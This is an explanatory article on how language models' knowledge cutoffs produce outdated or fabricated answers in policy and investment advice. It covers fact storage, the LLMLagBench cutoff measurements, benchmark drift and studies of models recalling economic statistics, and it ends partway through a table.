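# Outdated knowledge in language models used for policy and investment advice

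## Knowledge cutoffs, outdated facts and invented facts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns grammar and style as well as facts, such as capitals, chemical formulas, tax rates and the names of ministers. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and a model that answers from its training alone describes the world roughly as it stood then. This often does no harm, because some facts, such as the boiling point of water, don't change. It matters more for advice on a budget, a bond purchase or a sanctions policy, which depends on interest rates, laws and office-holders, and some of these will have changed since the cutoff.

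An outdated (or stale) answer was once true but no longer is, such as the name of a finance minister who has since been replaced. A fabricated answer was never true, for example a growth rate that no statistical office published or a report that nobody wrote. The two look alike to a reader. They have different causes, but both causes lie in how a model stores what it learned.

### How a model stores facts

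Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The model has no separate database. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe training as lossy compression, in which the weights retain only part of what the text contained, and how much they retain depends on the model's design and the mix of data.

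Much of what survives seems to sit in one type of component. A model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that the feed-forward step has nearly the same form as a lookup in a memory. Leaving out constant terms, it is

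FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector for the text so far, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K works as a key, and multiplying x by the keys scores how well each key matches x. The output is the sum of the corresponding rows of V, the values, weighted by those scores.

Earlier research summarised by Zucchet and colleagues suggests that a language model recalls a fact in several steps. If the model is asked about the prime minister of the United Kingdom, an early attention layer would combine the tokens of the country's name into one vector. The feed-forward layers would match that vector against their keys and add information that training has associated with the country. A late attention layer would then pick out the part the question concerns, here the head of government. This process has no dedicated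 place for the date on which that information was true.

Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people to study how such associations form. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. Learning went through three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Its score then plateaued at the level of an ideal model with no information about any particular person, and the length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. Finally, the model learned who was born where. It learned facts about rarely mentioned people most slowly. This would suggest that models learn less about events from the last months before a cutoff than about events from years earlier, because less has been written about the recent ones.

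As soon as the models had learned facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared in the data. When the researchers continued training on new people, the associations already in the feed-forward layers deteriorated quickly. These models had about 44 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a commercial system, and were trained on artificial biographies, so the damage may not happen at the same speed in commercial systems. However, the researchers chose this task because earlier work had found that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large ones do.

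### Why the gap keeps growing

That deterioration, usually called catastrophic forgetting, is one reason developers do not train a model on new text every week. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) adds that continued training is often impractical for the largest models. Major updates are therefore rare. A developer collects text up to some date, trains and tests the model, releases it, and then leaves the weights unchanged until a successor is ready.

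A model's knowledge is already out of date when it is released, and the lag grows each day the model stays in use. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5*, gives a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and an earliest retirement date of 9 June 2027. The lag was more than four months at launch and will exceed sixteen months before Anthropic withdraws the model. GPT-6 Astra has almost the same schedule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra* entry from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists a launch on 8 September 2026 and an end of life no sooner than a year later.

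Longer lags are easy to find. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), a personal tracker that links to the developers' own documents, lists a gap of thirteen months between the knowledge cutoff of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its release. Meta's Llama 4, which the tracker still listed as a current model in September 2026, has a cutoff of August 2024. Anyone can download Llama 4 and run it indefinitely, so no retirement date limits its lag. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, with a cutoff of August 2023, alongside Fable 5.

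These are all declared cutoffs, the dates that developers state. Jozefiak found no declared date for ten of the twenty models on his list. A declared date can also be misleading, because the effective cutoff, the date after which tests show a sharp drop in what a model can answer, is sometimes many months earlier. Pęzik and colleagues found this for several well-known models.

### Outdated answers and fabricated ones

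Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, built a finer classification than a split between outdated and fabricated. They took the dated histories of 1,342 facts from Wikidata, an open database, covering who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They then asked six freely available models 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. They sorted the answers using two checks. The first was for temporal drift, a change in the true answer after the model's cutoff, which they identified by comparing the holder at the cutoff with the holder in April 2026. For the second, they looked up when the person or company named by the model held the position. The examples below come from Llama 2, for which they used a cutoff of September 2022.

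| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | Whom the answer names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Head of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (right: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (right: Luis Enrique) |
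| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (right: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the recorded history | Coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (right: Jelavić) |

If somebody asks a language model in December 2026 who the British prime minister is, the category a wrong answer falls into depends on the model's knowledge cutoff. Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak on 5 July 2024 and handed over to Andy Burnham on 20 July 2026 (Starmer, *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026). The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records Burnham's appearance before a committee of MPs that November.

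If a model with a cutoff of June 2026, the date Anthropic gives for its whole current range, answers from memory and names Starmer, the answer is obsolete-current, because he is the most recent office-holder in its data. Sunak would be stale recall, because his name was already out of date when the training data ended. The name of somebody who never held the office would be a confabulation. For a hypothetical later model with a cutoff of October 2026, Burnham is stable-correct, and both Starmer and Sunak are anachronisms, because the training data included text about the second handover. Both models can therefore answer "Keir Starmer", but for different reasons. Replacing the first model with a newer one would probably correct the error, while the second needs a different fix because its data was already recent enough.

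Most of the wrong answers these six models gave about changed facts matched nobody in the timeline. Llama 2 gave 1,219 answers that fell into the three categories for changed facts. Of these, 355 (29%) named a real former holder, and the other 864 matched nobody. Counted the same way, the outdated share ranged from 14% for Qwen 2.5 to 48% for the larger of two Gemma 2 models. Elbadry and colleagues note that an answer can fail to match because Wikidata's history is incomplete or because the software missed an alias, so some "confabulations" may be real people. The models are also small, with at most nine billion weights, and many of the questions concern obscure clubs and companies. The mix could be quite different for a leading commercial model asked about a central bank governor.

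### Why fluent wording does not reveal a fact's age

When a language model answers from memory, it usually states facts without a source that a reader could check. Unlike a newspaper cutting, the answer has no date, and its style doesn't show how old the information is. Journalists who wrote about Governor Wolf in 2021 rightly used the present tense and didn't hedge. The model learned that tone along with the fact, so it states the fact just as confidently once it is out of date.

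The model's internal confidence is hardly more informative. One common measure is entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one continuation and high when it spreads over many. Elbadry and colleagues flagged answers with entropy above the 80th percentile, but this missed 55% of the stale recalls, and 31% of the stale recalls had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Asking again does not help much, because the model tends to retrieve the same old name each time. When the researchers traced which layers pushed the model towards its answer, they found nearly identical patterns for outdated and fabricated answers, with a mean correlation of 0.94. The team was able to train a detector that picks up drift from the model's internal state, but users cannot see that signal in the model's answer.

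The usual remedy is retrieval augmentation, in which software turns the question into a search, fetches passages from the web or a fixed collection, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then answers using both the passages and its memory. A good passage can supply this morning's exchange rate and a link to check it against. The model's weights do not change, so the next conversation starts from the old cutoff again. A person or the system must also decide that a search is necessary. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with access to search may fail to recognise a question as time-sensitive when this is not obvious, or may get incomplete results.

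### Why advice is more exposed than trivia

Requests for advice typically do not look time-sensitive. Someone who asks for the name of the prime minister knows that the answer can change and can check it in seconds. But a recommendation on whether a pension fund should hold more long-dated government bonds also rests on facts that change, such as the policy rate, inflation, the government's borrowing plans, the tax treatment of bonds, and perhaps the fiscal rules of a particular chancellor. The answer may mention only two of these, and the reader cannot check assumptions that are left unstated.

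In their tests, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood required intervention. The answer depends on the legal limit, which the question does not mention. The model relied on outdated American workplace standards with higher, less protective thresholds, without any warning that they might be out of date. EU rules of February 2024 had set the biological limit at 15 micrograms, but the researchers estimated that the model's data ended around October 2023, four months earlier. This is a single anecdote, but the same error can occur with any rule that changes after a model's data ends. An employer following the advice would have had no hint that a legal limit was involved.

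A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a recommendation rests on n premises, that each changes on average once every T years, and that L years have passed since the cutoff. If changes strike at random and at a constant rate, a given premise is still intact with probability exp(−L/T). If the premises change independently of one another, all n are intact with probability exp(−nL/T), and the chance that at least one has changed is

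P = 1 − exp(−nL/T)

Suppose each premise changes every five years on average (T) and the model's knowledge is a year and a half old (L), slightly more than the lag that Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra will have reached at their earliest retirement dates. The probability P that at least one premise is outdated is then 26% for one premise, 59% for three and 95% for ten. With a lag of four months, about that of a new model on release day, P is still 49% for ten premises. If the premises change at different rates, those rates add up, so one premise that changes twice a year, as a policy rate might, contributes as much risk as ten that change every five years.

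The figures are illustrative, and independence is the weakest assumption behind them. A general election can replace the finance minister, the budget rules and the tax plans in a single week, and a financial crisis changes interest rates, growth forecasts and bank regulation together. When premises tend to change together, the chance that at least one has changed is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where all ten change at once or not at all, it falls back to 26%. This helps the user little, because when something has changed, nearly everything has. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because budgets and fixed-term elections follow a calendar, so the chance of a change over the next eighteen months may be close to zero or close to one. P is also only the chance that some premise has changed. The advice may still be right, since a bond recommendation can remain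 sound under a new chancellor.

The general form has some empirical support. Elbadry and colleagues scored each fact with the same expression for a single premise, estimating the rate from how often the position had changed hands before the cutoff. Given one fact that had changed and one that had not, the expression gave the changed fact a higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This beat every measure of the model's own confidence or correctness they tested. The method worked only for facts with at least one earlier change on record, which made up 92% of the questions. It assigns zero risk to a position that has never changed hands, regardless of the holder's age.

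### Use in government and finance

Official figures show US federal use of generative AI growing fast from a low base, but they don't separate advice from other tasks. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers eleven agencies. Their reported uses of generative AI, which includes language models, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while AI uses of all types rose from 571 to 1,110. A reported use can be anything from drafting text to sorting images. The trade outlet FedScoop reported that most entries in the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses were still in pilot or pre-deployment phases. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told the outlet that the latest increase probably reflected better reporting as well as new use.

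Central banks are especially relevant here because their economists work with the figures that go out of date soonest. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Sirello and Tissot of the Bank for International Settlements, describes central banks exploring and deploying the technology in economic and monetary analysis, statistics production and financial supervision. In a trade survey of 31 central banks, most economics departments still relied on traditional forecasting models but now added machine learning or AI, a category much wider than chatbots, according to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026). Respondents to the same survey rated AI's effect on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% more than in 2023 and 2024, according to Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026).

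More than 60% of the central banks that responded to a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, said AI tools did not yet support their core operations, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*. Those that did use AI tools used them mainly for basic work, such as summarising data. The user supplies the figures for that task, so the model's knowledge cutoff matters less than when it has to recall them.

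## Measuring where a model's knowledge ends: LLMLagBench

Outsiders can rarely check a model's declared cutoff because developers seldom let them inspect the training data. They can instead estimate the effective cutoff by asking the model about events with known dates. LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz released in 2025, does this on a large scale, but users can also try it with a few of their own questions.

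### An earlier method: "Dated Data"

Cheng, Marone and colleagues had already estimated effective cutoffs in *Dated Data* (2024), without asking any questions. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

where p is the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Text that resembles the training data has low perplexity. The researchers compared versions of the same documents from different dates. The version with the lowest perplexity shows roughly where the model's knowledge of that source ends.

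The effective cutoffs often differed from the declared ones, and Pęzik and colleagues summarise two causes. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its newer editions still contain a lot of outdated content. The software meant to remove duplicate pages also misses many of them. If an archive holds nine old copies of an article and one new copy, a model will mostly learn the old version, even though the archive is recent.

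Because this method needs the model's probabilities, it works mainly for models with public weights. LLMLagBench needs only the answers, so it can also test commercial models.

### From 80,000 news items to 1,713 questions

The Lodz team started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. They grouped the items by topic within each day and selected stories that an average of ten outlets had covered. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, drafted 8,415 candidate questions from these stories. The researchers checked each one by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week of news.

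A question passed the check only if nobody could have answered it reliably before the press reported the event. A question about the identity of the victim of a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 meets this standard. The team rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday falls on the same date every year, and an April 2022 question about the winner of the 2021 Grand National, because that result was already a year old.

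All the questions in LLMLagBench come from eleven British and American news sites, and the Independent and the Daily Mail supplied just over half. The published examples lean towards celebrities, sport and crime. The benchmark therefore measures knowledge of widely reported news, and a model's knowledge of quarterly growth figures could end earlier. CutoffBench, a separate public test, is more relevant to investors because it uses financial time series as well as sports results, but it estimates only one cutoff per model.

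Every model received the same instructions to answer concisely, avoid speculation, and write "I don't know" if it did not know. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for a full match. A separate pass marked the cases in which a model had declined to answer. The researchers tested the grader against two people on 500 questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83.

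### How PELT finds a drop

With the scores in order of event date, the next step is to find the points where their average suddenly changes. The team used an algorithm called PELT, for Pruned Exact Linear Time. It cuts the sequence into segments and looks for the cuts that minimise a total cost. When the aim is to find changes in the average, a common form of that cost is

cost = Σ (score − mean of its segment)² + β · (number of cuts)

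The first term is small when the scores within each segment are similar. Adding a cut never increases this term, so the second term adds a penalty β for each cut. A cut therefore lowers the total only if it reduces the first term by more than β.

For example, the ten scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 have a mean of 1, and their squared distances from it add up to 8. A cut after the fifth score gives segments with means of 1.8 and 0.2, which reduces the sum of squared distances to 1.6. Adding a penalty of 2 for the cut brings the total to 3.6, which is still below 8, so the algorithm makes the cut. A second cut could reduce the sum by at most another 1.6 but would add another penalty of 2, so the algorithm stops at one.

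Trying every combination of cuts would be impossible with 1,713 questions. PELT works through the sequence in order, storing the best set of cuts up to each point. It discards earlier cut positions once they can no longer be part of the best solution, which is the "pruning" in its name. It does not need the number of drops in advance, but it describes the data as flat steps, so a gradual decline will also appear as one or more sudden drops.

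Individual scores are noisy. A model has an even chance of guessing who won a tennis semi-final between two named players, and the grader can be too generous. When a model answered that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025, the year he died, the grader could give it a high score because the answer sounded reasonable. The team checked a Polish model's answers to 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and only 20 (7.9%) earned full marks, too few to hide the drop. Results for some well-documented models also support the method. The detected drop matches the developer's declared cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-4o (October 2023) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (June 2024).

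### Results for Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3

The table compares the detected drops with the developers' dates and with the date each model gave when the researchers asked for its cutoff.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops found | Mean score in each period (0–2) | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Autumn 2023 | Nov 2024 and Jan 2025 | 1.67 at first, 0.04 from Jan 2025 | 77% |
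| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023 and Dec 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 32% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023 and May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | 46% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 0.36, 0.14 | 13% |

Grok-4, from Elon Musk's xAI, is the simplest case. Its two drops are only six weeks apart, so they amount to one late boundary, which agrees with the declared date. The date the model gave was about a year too early.

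The gap is much wider for GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released with public weights. The model gave its cutoff as September 2021, almost three years before the declared date, and the detected drop lies between the two. A model cannot look up its training records, so it generates a plausible date as it would any other fact. September 2021 was the cutoff of the older GPT-3.5, and text about that model may well have supplied the answer. GPT-OSS-120B may still know something about events after the detected drop. On the leaderboard by Pęzik and colleagues, it averaged 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. The difference suggests that some text from 2024 reached the model, but too little to rely on.

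The two versions of Google's Gemma 3 have the same declared cutoff, but the smaller one scored only 0.36 even for the years its training data covered. The last detected drop in its score comes four months earlier than the larger one's. A small model retains fewer facts, so its effective cutoff is harder to locate. The cutoff is also less useful to know, because the model's answers about earlier years are mostly wrong too.

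How a model handles questions about events after its cutoff matters at least as much as the cutoff date. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of these later questions, so it answered at most 5% wrongly. GPT-OSS-120B attempted 68% and averaged 0.19 points over all the later questions, including those it declined. Any answer that gets credit earns at least one point, so the model earned credit on at most 19% of the questions and gave answers that earned none on at least 49%. The same calculation gives at least 41% for the larger Gemma 3 and at least 73% for the smaller one. These models had explicit instructions not to speculate, and users who leave such instructions out may well get more guesses.

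A model may also decline questions it could answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a declared cutoff of January 2025, but its monthly average score was exactly zero from July 2024 to June 2025, and it declined 99% of the questions after the last drop in its scores. When asked, it gave July 2024 as its cutoff. Google may have trained it to decline questions about anything later, even if its training data included some of those events.

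### Why some models drop twice

Claude Sonnet 4's first drop came almost two years before its declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the initial training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a limited amount of newer text. Models are normally trained in stages. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes three: training on a huge collection of web text, then on a smaller set of high-quality specialist text, and then training as an assistant.

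Another possible explanation, which does not require separate training stages, is that models know less about the last months before a cutoff because people had written less about those months by then. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* lists recent topics among those that models know little about. If this shortage of text were the whole explanation, scores would fall gradually towards the cutoff, and the decline would start later in models with later cutoffs.

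Some models' monthly scores on the leaderboard show such a decline. GPT-5, with a declared cutoff of 30 September 2024, averaged 1.86 for May 2024, 0.91 for July, 0.51 for September and 0.03 for December. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 1.50 for December 2024 to 0.62 for February 2025 and 0.14 for May, although the leaderboard lists its cutoff as August 2025. Both declines took about half a year.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score, by contrast, fell to 0.54 for April 2024 but rose again to 1.21 for November 2024, just before the final drop. A later round of training on newer text could explain why the model knew more about November than about April, but a lack of text about recent events can't.

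However, training stages probably don't explain the drop that 18 of the 44 models on the leaderboard have in February 2023. These models come from at least ten developers, and it is unlikely that so many companies ended a training stage in the same month. The rival explanation does not account for this drop any better, because the drop's date does not move with the cutoff. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both have it, although their last drops are in September 2023 and January 2025 respectively.

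A shared cause seems more likely. The March 2023 questions may have been harder, since models without a lasting drop also did worse on that month's events. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 1.61 for February to 1.11 for March, then recovered to 1.54 by May. One month of harder questions would make PELT more likely to place a cut there, but it does not explain why other models' scores stayed lower. Shared web data could explain that, because many developers draw on the same public archives, and *Dated Data* had linked effective cutoffs to flaws in Common Crawl. The published scores are not enough to separate these two causes.

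Claude Sonnet 4's first drop was also less harmful than it looks. The share of questions it declined rose from 28.7% before February 2023 to 46.8% afterwards. If declined questions scored zero, the answers it did give were just as accurate, averaging about 1.75 in both periods (1.25 ÷ 0.713 and 0.93 ÷ 0.532). Still, a user who saw only the declared cutoff of January 2025 would not expect the model to decline nearly half of the questions about the two years before it.

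### The live leaderboard and the dates developers publish

In August 2026 the leaderboard still had no model released in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall average, 1.46, followed by Grok-4 (1.37), Grok-3 (1.33) and GPT-5 (1.32). The average covers every question up to October 2025, so a model can score higher because its cutoff is later as well as because it recalls more.

Some declared cutoffs are close to the measured ones. Gemini 3 Pro shows almost no decline until its only drop, in December 2024, one month before its declared cutoff. The gap between the last drop and the declared cutoff is five months for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and seven for Claude Opus 4.5. The questions stop on 22 October 2025, so the leaderboard cannot locate later cutoffs, such as the April 2026 date declared for GPT-6 Astra. Users of such models have to rely on declared dates or run their own tests.

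Part of the gap arises because a declared date can mean different things. Anthropic has published two dates for many of its models. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, while the training data cutoff covers the full range of its training data. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a list based mainly on developers' documentation, Anthropic is the only company that publishes both.

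The two dates can be months apart. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page gives February 2025 as the reliable date and July 2025 as the training date. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* adds that the public web data ended in February 2025, so the later date probably refers to other material, such as text from contractors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave January and July 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave August 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation gives June 2026 for both dates.

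Someone checking whether a model's training data reliably covers a new tax law should use the reliable date, but pages don't always make clear which date they give. Anthropic's help page listed one date for each model and said the model "was trained on data up until" then. That date was the reliable date for Sonnet 4.6 (August 2025) but the training date for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 (July 2025). A reader would conclude that Sonnet 4.6's knowledge extended only one month past Sonnet 4.5's, when its reliable knowledge extended seven months further.

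Developers also revise these dates. In mid-2025 Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge as reliable up to March 2025. The documentation the Lodz team consulted later that year gave January 2025, much closer to the drop they detected in December 2024. The model's average score was 0.23 for events in January 2025 and zero for February and March.

### Benchmarks go out of date too

The questions in LLMLagBench are about events on particular dates, so their answers do not change. Many other tests of factual knowledge include questions about the present but keep the answers from the year of publication. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still lists China as the correct answer to a question about the world's most populous country, so a model is marked wrong for answering "India", which has since overtaken China.

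Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common this is in five widely used benchmarks. They first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those with a factual answer that can change. They then searched the web for the current answers in July 2025 and calculated a Dataset Drift Score:

DDS = (1/n) · Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*]

Here n is the number of time-sensitive questions, yᵢ is the benchmark's stored answer to question i, and yᵢ* is the current answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree, so the score is the share of time-sensitive questions with an outdated answer. The last column of the table is this score times the share of questions that are time-sensitive, which gives the share of the whole benchmark that is outdated.

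| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Dataset Drift Score | Outdated share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 2.2% | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 13.8% | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 10.2% | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 19.6% | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 11.2% | 28.26% | 3.2% |

The effect on an overall score is therefore modest, but it lowers the scores of models with newer knowledge. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer to 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. An office that used such a test to choose a model for current policy questions could pick the more outdated one.

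The drift scores are uncertain. When Jiang and colleagues had people check 105 of the search results, about 10% were wrong, and a wrong search result can be mistaken for a change in the world. The BoolQ score is particularly doubtful. GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 77.78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. If the stored answer was outdated for 63.78% of them, then on at least 41.56% of the questions the model was correct and the benchmark would mark it wrong. The paper reports only 17.11% for such cases, so at least one of the three numbers is probably incorrect. The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions also match another model's accuracy on the same benchmarks to two decimal places, which may point to a copying error.

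## Economic and market data recalled from memory: two studies

LLMLagBench tests a model's knowledge of events in the news. Economic advice also depends on numbers, and a model can correctly recall that a central bank raised interest rates in a certain month but give the wrong inflation rate for that month. Two studies measured how well models recall such numbers without search or documents. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 on American economic statistics. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, on stock prices and news headlines as well as economic statistics.

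### Claude Sonnet 3.5 on four American series

Crane and Soto work at the Federal Reserve Board, and Karra at Carnegie Mellon University. They asked the model for the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over four quarters, and the annualised quarterly growth of real GDP and industrial production, which is how much each would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. They instructed the model to reason step by step and end with a single number, even if it was unsure. Because the output varied between runs, they asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

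The table shows the root mean squared error against the fully revised figures, in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more than small ones.

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
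| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

For recent decades, the model's unemployment and inflation figures were accurate enough for most purposes, but its GDP figures were not, since an error of one point can make a weak quarter look healthy. The correlation between recalled and published GDP growth was 0.79, so the model's figures account for about 62% (0.79²) of the variation. The GDP figures followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. For industrial production, the model missed nearly all such swings.

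Unemployment changes slowly, so even a rough memory of the year gives nearly the right number. Growth varies much more from quarter to quarter, so the model has to recall each value separately. The larger errors for early decades may reflect a shortage of text from before the internet. However, the economy was also more volatile then, so a model that remembered only a smoothed version of history would have made larger errors for those decades anyway.

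Errors also grew near the model's knowledge cutoff of April 2024. For most of the four series, they roughly doubled in the year before the cutoff, although this is based on only a few quarters. The model still gave figures for dates up to 2027, but these followed a smooth path and did not show the weak GDP growth of early 2025. The prompt required a number. Without that requirement, the model might have given an ordinary user a warning instead.

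### Blending first releases with revisions

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP soon after a quarter ends and revise it as fuller data arrive. Each published version is called a data vintage. For example, an agency might first report growth of 2.0% for a quarter and later revise it to 3.0%. Someone studying why the central bank cut interest rates at the time needs the 2.0% figure, because it was the only one officials had, while someone studying how the economy performed needs the 3.0% figure.

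Crane and colleagues asked the model for each version separately. They then tested whether the answers depended only on the version requested, using data for 1980 to 2019. If the model recalled the revised figure and nothing else, the first release would not help to predict its answer. But it did help, and the revised figure likewise helped to predict the model's answer about the first release. The researchers also fitted a weighted average:

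model's answer = w · first release + (1 − w) · revised figure + error

The weight w was 0.41 when they asked for the revised figure and 0.66 when they asked for the first release. In the invented example, the model would therefore typically answer 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and 2.3% when asked for the first release. Neither number appeared in any vintage, so both answers are fabricated, even though they are made from two genuine figures. The weights are averages over 160 quarters, and individual answers scattered widely around the values they imply, with a typical error of about 1.4 points.

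This blending fits what is known about how models store facts. Newspapers report the first published figure for a quarter, while later books and papers use the revised one, and much of this text doesn't identify the version. Models trained on it therefore associate both numbers with the same quarter.

### Blending a quarter with its neighbours

The model's GDP series was much smoother than the published one, as if each figure were an average of several quarters. If that average includes later quarters, the model's picture of a given moment contains information from the future. To test for this, the researchers asked for the first release of each quarter and told the model not to use data for any later quarter. They then compared two quantities:

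recall error = published growth this quarter − model's figure for this quarter

surprise = published growth next quarter − professional forecast of it

The forecasts come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists. If these economists use all the information available, nobody can predict the surprise, so it should be unrelated to the model's error about the current quarter. A relationship would suggest that next quarter's growth had leaked into the answer.

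A simple comparison found no relationship between unexpected growth in the next quarter and the model's figure for the current quarter. A relationship appeared after Crane and colleagues controlled for the forecast and for growth in the current and two previous quarters. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, an extra percentage point of unexpected growth in the next quarter was associated with a figure about 0.16 points higher for the current quarter. The effect was 0.27 points for 1960 to 1989 and close to zero for the whole period with the pandemic included. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

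The test also depends on how good the professional forecasts are. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, object that it relies on the strong assumption that the forecasters are fully rational. Crane and colleagues reply that a model with better foresight than the professionals would be unlikely to make predictable mistakes about the present. But the survey takes place in the middle of a quarter, while the prompt allowed the model to use data for the whole quarter. Strong employment in the final month could both raise the model's estimate of current growth and foreshadow a surprise in the next quarter. The same pattern would appear without any leak of future data.

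### Release dates

To simulate a past forecaster, a model must also correctly identify which figures were public on a given day. For every day over 60 weeks from January 2014, the researchers told the model it was 5 p.m. on that day and asked for the latest month covered by each of 13 economic indicators. They marked an indicator as a problem on any day when more than half of ten answers named a month whose figure had not yet come out.

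Each indicator was wrong in this way on fewer than 7% of days, but the days differed, so at least one of the 13 was wrong on 20.2% of days. An average rate of 1.7% per indicator would produce that total if the errors were independent. The paper's abstract describes such an error as likely on any given day, which overstates the measured rate of one day in five. However, the count excludes days when four answers in ten were wrong, and a real forecaster follows more than 13 indicators.

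Most mistakes fell within a few days of a release. The US employment report came out on January 9 in 2015, but the model answered as if it had been published about a week earlier, as the usual schedule would suggest. A simulated forecaster would therefore have had the December unemployment rate before anyone in the markets did.

The opposite error, naming an old figure when a newer one was available, was more common. The researchers tried to reduce it by telling the model to choose the newer release whenever it was at least 51% sure. This made answers on construction spending more accurate, but answers on consumer prices became less accurate because the model named unpublished figures more often.

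### GPT-4o on indices, share prices and headlines

Lopez-Lira and colleagues at the University of Florida asked GPT-4o for values from January 1990 to February 2025, well past the model's October 2023 cutoff. The table shows the average absolute errors.

| Series | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
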